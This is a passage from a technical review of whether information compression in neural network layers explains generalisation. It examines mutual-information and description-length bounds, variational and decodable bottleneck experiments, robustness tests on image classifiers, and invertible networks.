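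The estimate of I(X;T|Y) is also only an upper bound. For Gaussian noise, it equals the average squared distance between the activations of two images of the same class, divided by twice the noise variance. For one network the estimates ranged from 5,330 to 57,783, although 9.6 nats is enough to tell 15,000 images apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tight clusters of same-class activations go with small generalisation gaps than that low mutual information does.

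### Describing all the representations together

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose replacing mutual information with a description length. They illustrate the difference with a threshold rule on the numbers between 0 and 1, which predicts label 1 for inputs above some τ and label 0 otherwise. This is one of the simplest rules to learn. If half of the inputs lie above τ, a prediction carries 1 bit about its input. A mutual-information bound of the kind they examine includes this bit for every example, so the total grows in proportion to the number of examples and the bound never shrinks.

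Describing the predictions together takes far fewer bits. With 50,000 training examples and 50,000 new ones for comparison, all 100,000 inputs can be sorted by size, and the predictions are then fully described by the point where they switch from 0 to 1. That description takes about 17 bits, which gives a bound of about 0.02.

Their main theorem applies this idea to representations. Take the n training examples and n new ones, and compute T for all of them. The description length, L, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of these 2n representations and a prior. The prior may depend on the labels, but it must stay the same if one swaps the representations of two examples with the same label. For K classes and a loss between 0 and 1,

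average generalisation gap ≤ 2√([2L + K + 2] / n).

The condition on the prior makes the bound large when the encoder memorises. In the example with 1,000 training examples, T is 1 for the 500 training inputs of class 1 and 0 for about 500 new inputs of the same class. The prior cannot favour the training inputs, so it must spread its probability over all ways to choose 500 inputs out of 1,000. The encoder's divergence from the prior is then about 690 nats, and the bound is 2.4, which guarantees nothing. For an encoder that outputs the true class of every input, the divergence is zero and the bound is 0.13.

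The full theorem also allows a simpler encoder to replace the original if the resulting change in the gap is added to the bound. Without this step, an encoder that copies its input would add a lot to the bound. For the eight strings, the copy can be replaced by an encoder that outputs 000 for every string starting with 0 and 100 for the others. This reduces the encoder's contribution to the bound to zero, and the predictions stay the same if the rest of the network reads only the first digit. The bound can therefore be small for a noiseless network whose exact I(X;T) is at its maximum.

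The theorem doesn't say how to find the best replacement, and the description length involves new data. Sefidgaran and colleagues used the theorem to guide training and did not calculate the bound. They started from the variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to a layer and penalises its divergence from one fixed Gaussian prior. They replaced this prior with five Gaussians per class, adjusted during training. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder, this raised test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average over five runs. The improvement is encouraging for class-dependent priors, but a better prior can help training even if the bound is loose.

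### Which term does the work

A correct bound needs the encoder term, I(E;D). Without it, the memorising encoder would violate the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The activation term, I(X;T|Y), is optional, because taking the whole network as the encoder removes it and leaves a bound in terms of I(W;D), much like that of Xu and Raginsky.

Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that the encoder term has a simple upper limit of its own. The encoder is a function of the weights, so if the weights come from a finite set,

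I(E;D) ≤ H(E) ≤ H(W) ≤ average description length of the weights.

A network whose weights have a short description has a small encoder term, whether or not its layers compress their inputs. But a network whose layers compress their inputs can still have weights that take many bits to describe.

The activation term can still be useful, because the bound can then leave out the weights of later layers. Kawaguchi and colleagues report estimates of both terms for the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest test loss.

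| Layer | I(X;T\|Y) | I(E;D) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 57,783 | 0 | 57,783 |
| 2 | 17,790 | 3,714 | 21,504 |
| 3 | 15,429 | 948,900 | 964,330 |
| 4 | 7,695 | 2,124,700 | 2,132,400 |
| 5 | 5,330 | 5,824,400 | 5,829,700 |

Using the second layer instead of the fifth lowers the sum from 5.8 million to about 21,500. This is still too large to give a guarantee, because with 15,000 examples the square root is about 1 even if G₃ is 1 and the other G terms are zero.

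The sum of the activation and encoder terms is smallest at a layer close to the input, which compresses much less than the later layers. In the deeper layers, the activation term keeps falling, but the encoder term grows by far more. For this network, the deep-layer compression that the 2017 theory relied on does not affect the bound.

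## Do networks that compress more predict better on new data?

Compression could still help networks generalise where no theorem guarantees it, so researchers have also tested the link directly. Some train many networks, measure how much each one compresses, and check whether those that compress more have smaller generalisation gaps. Such a correlation can arise even if compression doesn't help, because a setting like weight decay can independently tighten clusters and improve predictions. The correlation between compression and benchmark scores in language models has the same weakness. Other researchers intervene by adding a penalty on information, keeping the rest of the training the same, and measuring the effect on the error on new data.

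### Adding the penalty explicitly

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, built the penalty into an ordinary classifier. For each input, one layer computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit, and T is a random draw from these Gaussians. The rest of the network predicts the label from T. Training minimises

cross-entropy + β × average D(p(T|x)‖r(T)),

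where r is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every unit. As in Information Dropout, the average divergence is an upper bound on I(X;T). A unit's cost follows the same formula as the cost of storing a weight under a Gaussian prior. A unit that ignores the input, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, costs nothing, and one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs 2.3 nats. The noise stays on for new inputs, so the penalty limits the information that actually gets through.

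On MNIST, the method lowered the test error from 1.38% to 1.13%, which is 25 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. Dropout reached 1.34%. The best alternative, an earlier team's penalty on overconfident predictions, reached 1.17%, or four more mistakes than the method made. Alemi and colleagues did not claim that their method was the best regulariser, and said that showing this would take many more experiments.

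The error was lowest for β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on I(X;T) was 10 to 100 bits, although identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits. With a smaller β, the network reduced its noise almost to zero and overfitted. With a larger β, fewer than 3.3 bits got through and the error rose sharply. The networks with the lowest error therefore compressed their input but kept far more information than they needed to identify the digit.

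For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a new classifier on the output of the second-to-last layer of a pretrained Inception-ResNet, an image network with 80.4% accuracy.

| New classifier | Accuracy | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no penalty | 78.75% | Not measured |
| Noise, β = 0 | 78.87% | Over 10,000 bits |
| Noise, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | About 45 bits |

Noise alone hardly helped, so the gain of 1.25 points came from the penalty. But the classifier was still slightly worse than the original network, and its input features had already been learned from a million labelled images without any such penalty.

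### Robustness

Alemi and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, images with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. They tried to make three networks label 30 ImageNet pictures as "soccer ball". They succeeded with all 30 pictures on the original network and on a new classifier without noise, but with only 17 on the classifier with the penalty, which also required changes several times larger.

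Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found that such results had probably overestimated the benefit. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so they fail if the gradient is uninformative, even when a harmful change exists nearby. One sign of this problem was that the bottleneck networks exceeded 10% accuracy against attacks that could change every pixel by up to half of its range. Such attacks can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier of ten digits should do better than 10%. Korshunova and colleagues then used a smaller limit and restarted a stronger attack from many random points, which reduced the accuracy of the MNIST networks to zero.

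Researchers tested a variant on CIFAR-10 that compares T with a separate Gaussian for each class, and so penalises I(X;T|Y). Against the strongest combination of attacks, ordinary networks had zero accuracy, while some bottleneck networks did significantly better. The results varied greatly with the random seed, and one of the best networks classified only 15.8% of the attacked images correctly. The researchers called the comparison with ordinary networks inconclusive.

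Another test used a toy problem that should have suited the bottleneck. The sign of one number always gives the label, and the sign of a second number gives it 90% of the time. One bit about the first number is therefore enough to predict the label. Small changes are also less likely to flip the first number's sign, because it ranges up to 10 and the second only up to 1. A trained bottleneck classifier still relied partly on the second number, so small changes to that number could make it misclassify inputs. Even when the ideal solution ignores a feature, training with the compression penalty may not find that solution.

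*Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) has since revived the robustness results, reporting better accuracy and robustness on MNIST than with other bottleneck objectives. But it uses a one-step attack, the kind that gave misleading results in earlier work. And comparing bottleneck objectives with each other does not show the effect of adding one to a network.

### A paired comparison from 2026

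In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied models that first predict concepts people can understand, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts. They compared models with and without a penalty that limits the information the concepts carry about the image, keeping the data, training recipe and main network the same. They tried two versions of the penalty on several kinds of model and averaged five runs of each.

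On CUB, a set of bird photographs, class accuracy rose for all seven kinds of model, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On aPY, a set of everyday objects and animals, two kinds gained 5 to 6 points. On AwA2, another set of animal photographs, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points. According to the abstract, the penalised models consistently outperform the originals, but the AwA2 results do not support this. Galliamov and colleagues also selected the best settings for the penalty, which may account for some of the smaller gains.

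This is the best evidence here that an information penalty can improve accuracy in a matched comparison, but it concerns an unusual layer, whose concepts can carry image details unrelated to their meaning. The penalty targets these details. An unrestricted network still reached 91.9% accuracy on the bird photographs, compared with 77.8% for the best penalised model.

### Penalising only what a classifier can use

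I(X;T) counts every detail of the input, including details that the rest of the network has no way to extract. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with the information that a chosen family V of classifiers can use. The usable information about the label is

H(Y) − the lowest average log loss that any classifier in V can reach.

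If V contains every possible classifier, the usable information equals I(T;Y). Suppose instead that V contains only classifiers that split T at one threshold and give one prediction on each side. In the earlier example, both networks have the outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and I(T;Y) is 1 bit for both. The usable information is also 1 bit for the network whose classes a threshold can separate, but only 0.31 bits for the one whose classes alternate.

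The penalty targets differences between examples of the same class. For example, each training picture of a dog might get an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. If a classifier in V can learn these labels from T, then T distinguishes individual dogs in a way that V could use to memorise them. Training therefore adds three or four extra classifiers that are trained to predict such labels, and adjusts the layers below so that these classifiers fail.

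Dubois and colleagues proved that if no classifier in V can distinguish inputs of the same class, and some classifier in V predicts the label as well as possible, then every classifier in V that fits the training data best also does as well as possible on new data. These conditions must hold for all inputs, but during training we can check them only on the training set. The memorising encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues would pass that check because it gives all training examples of a class the same representation T.

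In their main experiment, they trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, froze it, and then trained new classifiers on its output. They avoided high learning rates and other settings that might regularise the network by accident. They also searched for the worst case, a classifier that fits the training data but does as badly as possible on the test images. The table gives the log loss on the test images, where lower is better.

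| How they trained the encoder | Average classifier | Worst classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Noise only | 4.34 | 8.61 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Variational bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Decodable bottleneck | 1.38 | 1.41 |

Both bottlenecks helped a lot, and the decodable one did best. Raising its β steadily shrank the gap between training and test performance, until the encoder started to lose information about the label. Since only β changed, this is good evidence that the penalty reduces overfitting. But the setting favours strong penalties. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30 nats, and the unregularised encoders led to classifiers that scored worse than this because they were confidently wrong. In standard training, the decodable bottleneck did slightly worse than dropout.

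Dubois and colleagues also measured this usable information in 562 convolutional networks that all fitted their training data. The networks differed in depth, width, dropout, batch size, weight decay, learning rate and the size of T. The measure's Kendall rank correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.47, so it ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The four other measures they computed, including one of sharpness, had correlations of 0.23 to 0.39.

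### Networks that keep everything

If good predictions required hidden layers to discard information, a network whose hidden layers cannot discard any should do badly. *i-RevNet* tests this with an invertible network. Each block splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a stack of ordinary layers. Computing F(b) again and subtracting it recovers a, so F itself need not be invertible. With a = 3, b = 2 and F(b) = b², the output is 2 and 7, and 7 − 2² gives back 3. Other networks shrink the image by dropping values, whereas this one rearranges neighbouring pixels into extra channels. Only the last step, which averages over positions and computes 1,000 class scores, loses information.

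| Network | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, 56 layers | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, layers the size of the image | 26.7% | 29 million |

The invertible network matched the ResNet when it had about seven times as many parameters, but its error was 2 points higher when it had a similar number. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, who designed it, had not tuned it much and thought more engineering could narrow the difference.

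The result agrees with what Saxe and colleagues found in small networks, and it is harder to attribute to a faulty estimator because the inverse is exact. A low I(X;T) in the hidden layers is therefore not necessary for good predictions on ImageNet. Compression could still help, since nobody has tested whether a similar network with a compression penalty would do better.

Jacobsen and his co-authors proposed a different explanation, that activations for images of the same class move closer together from layer to layer while the classes move apart. Binned measurements record this clustering as compression. The information that distinguishes two dogs remains in very small differences between activations, so tiny changes to the activations in many directions lead to large changes in the image reconstructed by reversing the network.

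### Testing the input-compression bound

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, tested the formula that turns I(X;T) into a limit on the generalisation gap. They used idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. For any image, the outputs of such networks over all random starting weights follow a calculable Gaussian distribution. This makes T random, so I(X;T) is finite, and they could bracket it between two estimates without choosing bins.

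They trained thousands of these networks to distinguish two classes from up to 2,000 images, varying the depth, activation function, regularisation, training time and number of images. At the confidence level they chose, the gap should stay within the bound at least 95% of the time. It did so in 100% of cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 94% on EuroSAT satellite images, 59% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The bound held much more often for accurate networks, partly because a network with a test accuracy of 80% cannot have a gap above 20 points.

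They also trained networks on 1,000 satellite images with true or random labels, at several strengths of regularisation.

| Labels | Regularisation | I(X;T), nats | Training accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.1 | 4.9–5.4 | 97.9% | −0.8 |
| Random | 0.1 | 3.7–3.8 | 71.3% | 21.3 |
| True | 0.001 | 5.8–7.4 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Random | 0.001 | 6.4–9.0 | 100% | 50.0 |

When a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels both fitted their labels perfectly, the random-label network held somewhat more information about its inputs, as the theory predicts. With stronger regularisation, the random-label network held less information than the true-label network, yet its generalisation gap was much larger. So I(X;T) alone does not distinguish memorising from learning, even in a setting where researchers can measure it well.

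Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, Kendall's correlation between the bound and the gap ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on Fashion-MNIST, which means the bound ordered 60% to 70% of pairs correctly. In a larger experiment that included other networks, training accuracy usually ranked the gaps better than the bound did. Galloway and colleagues also warn against applying these results to ordinary networks, since infinitely wide ones behave like kernel regression, a simpler method.

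### Learning dynamical systems

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a bottleneck loss while networks learned to predict the next step of a moving system. They simulated six systems with three variables each, including the chaotic Lorenz system, and used a random rotation to turn each system's variables into ten noisy numbers. The networks trained on three of the systems, then had to predict the other three as well as new rotations of the ones they had trained on.

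Each network had 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, a trained bottleneck layer, and a linear output. Without the bottleneck layer, the network fitted the training data but failed on new rotations and new systems. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalisation. But the bottleneck layer was the only part that learned by gradient descent, so removing it removed most of the learning along with the compression. The error also fell as the layer widened to ten units, the size of the input, and rose only slightly beyond that, although the activations mostly varied in three directions.

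In Rajpal and Goodman's experiment, the bottleneck loss rose early in training and then fell, while the prediction error fell throughout. They set β = 1, so this loss is the information the representation holds about the recurrent units minus the information it holds about the next step, and its later fall looks like a compression phase. But their formula assumes Gaussian variables, and it gives infinity here because the representation is an exact linear function of the recurrent units. Any finite value therefore depends on rounding or added noise. They leave open whether networks could generalise like this without a compressed representation.

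### A measure from the training run

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had shown that I(X;T) can miss memorisation by the encoder. Yang and colleagues made the missing part explicit with an inequality. Let Xₙ be all the training inputs, Tₙ their representations, and E the trained encoder. Then

I(Xₙ;Tₙ) ≤ I(Xₙ;Tₙ|E) + I(Xₙ;E).

The first term on the right is the usual bottleneck quantity, computed as if the encoder were fixed. The second is the information the encoder itself contains about the training inputs. Like I(E;D), it cannot exceed the description length of the weights. For the encoder that memorised 1,000 labels, the second term is much larger than the first.

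Their experiments use the quantity based on predicting each block of training labels from the blocks before it, rather than measuring either term. Suppose 1,000 images are split into blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500, and the labels in those blocks take 3.3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8 bits each to encode, for a total of 1,430 bits. If the final network's loss on the whole training set is 20 bits, subtracting it leaves 1,410 bits, or about 1.4 bits per image. The actual experiments used up to 40 blocks of growing size.

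On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets with three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 images. They matched the settings of Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose published figures they used for comparison. The table gives linear correlations with the generalisation gap.

| Quantity | Gap in loss | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|
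| Remainder | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| I(X;T), smallest over the layers | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| I(X;T), average over the layers | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| I(W;D) | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The average I(X;T) had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, almost as high as the remainder's 0.88. Its main weakness is therefore that its relationship with the gap is not linear.

The CIFAR-100 experiment used 99 networks and varied the depth, weight decay or dropout rate one at a time. The correlations were similarly strong. Three networks that had barely learned their training data had a negative remainder, which cannot be a description length. Neither experiment varied compression while holding the rest fixed.

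The high correlation is also less surprising than it seems, because the method comes close to measuring the gap directly. Each block is new data when the network predicts its labels. With 40 growing blocks, the last one contains about an eighth of the training set, so the measure includes the loss of a nearly fully trained network on images it has not seen. The remainder is an average of such losses minus the training loss, and the gap is the loss on new data minus the training loss. The method needs no extra data, but it gives little evidence about the cause of the gap.

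Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error from the remainder, but the published version guarantees nothing. It takes n training examples and n′ new ones, divided at random, and excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. Consider a network that makes no training errors and gets every new example wrong. The probability that a random division puts all the errors among the new examples is 1 divided by the number of possible divisions. The threshold is a number below 1 divided by the same number of divisions, so it is always smaller than this probability. The bound therefore never excludes this outcome, however small the remainder is. The version for training with random batches has the same problem.

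A separate proof shows that the remainder limits the description length, but it requires a condition that Yang and colleagues say can fail when a network memorises strongly. Even where the condition holds, the result supports the idea that networks generalise because their weights have a short description, which is an alternative to the 2017 theory. The remainder does not depend on what the hidden layers retain about the input, so an invertible network could have a small remainder.
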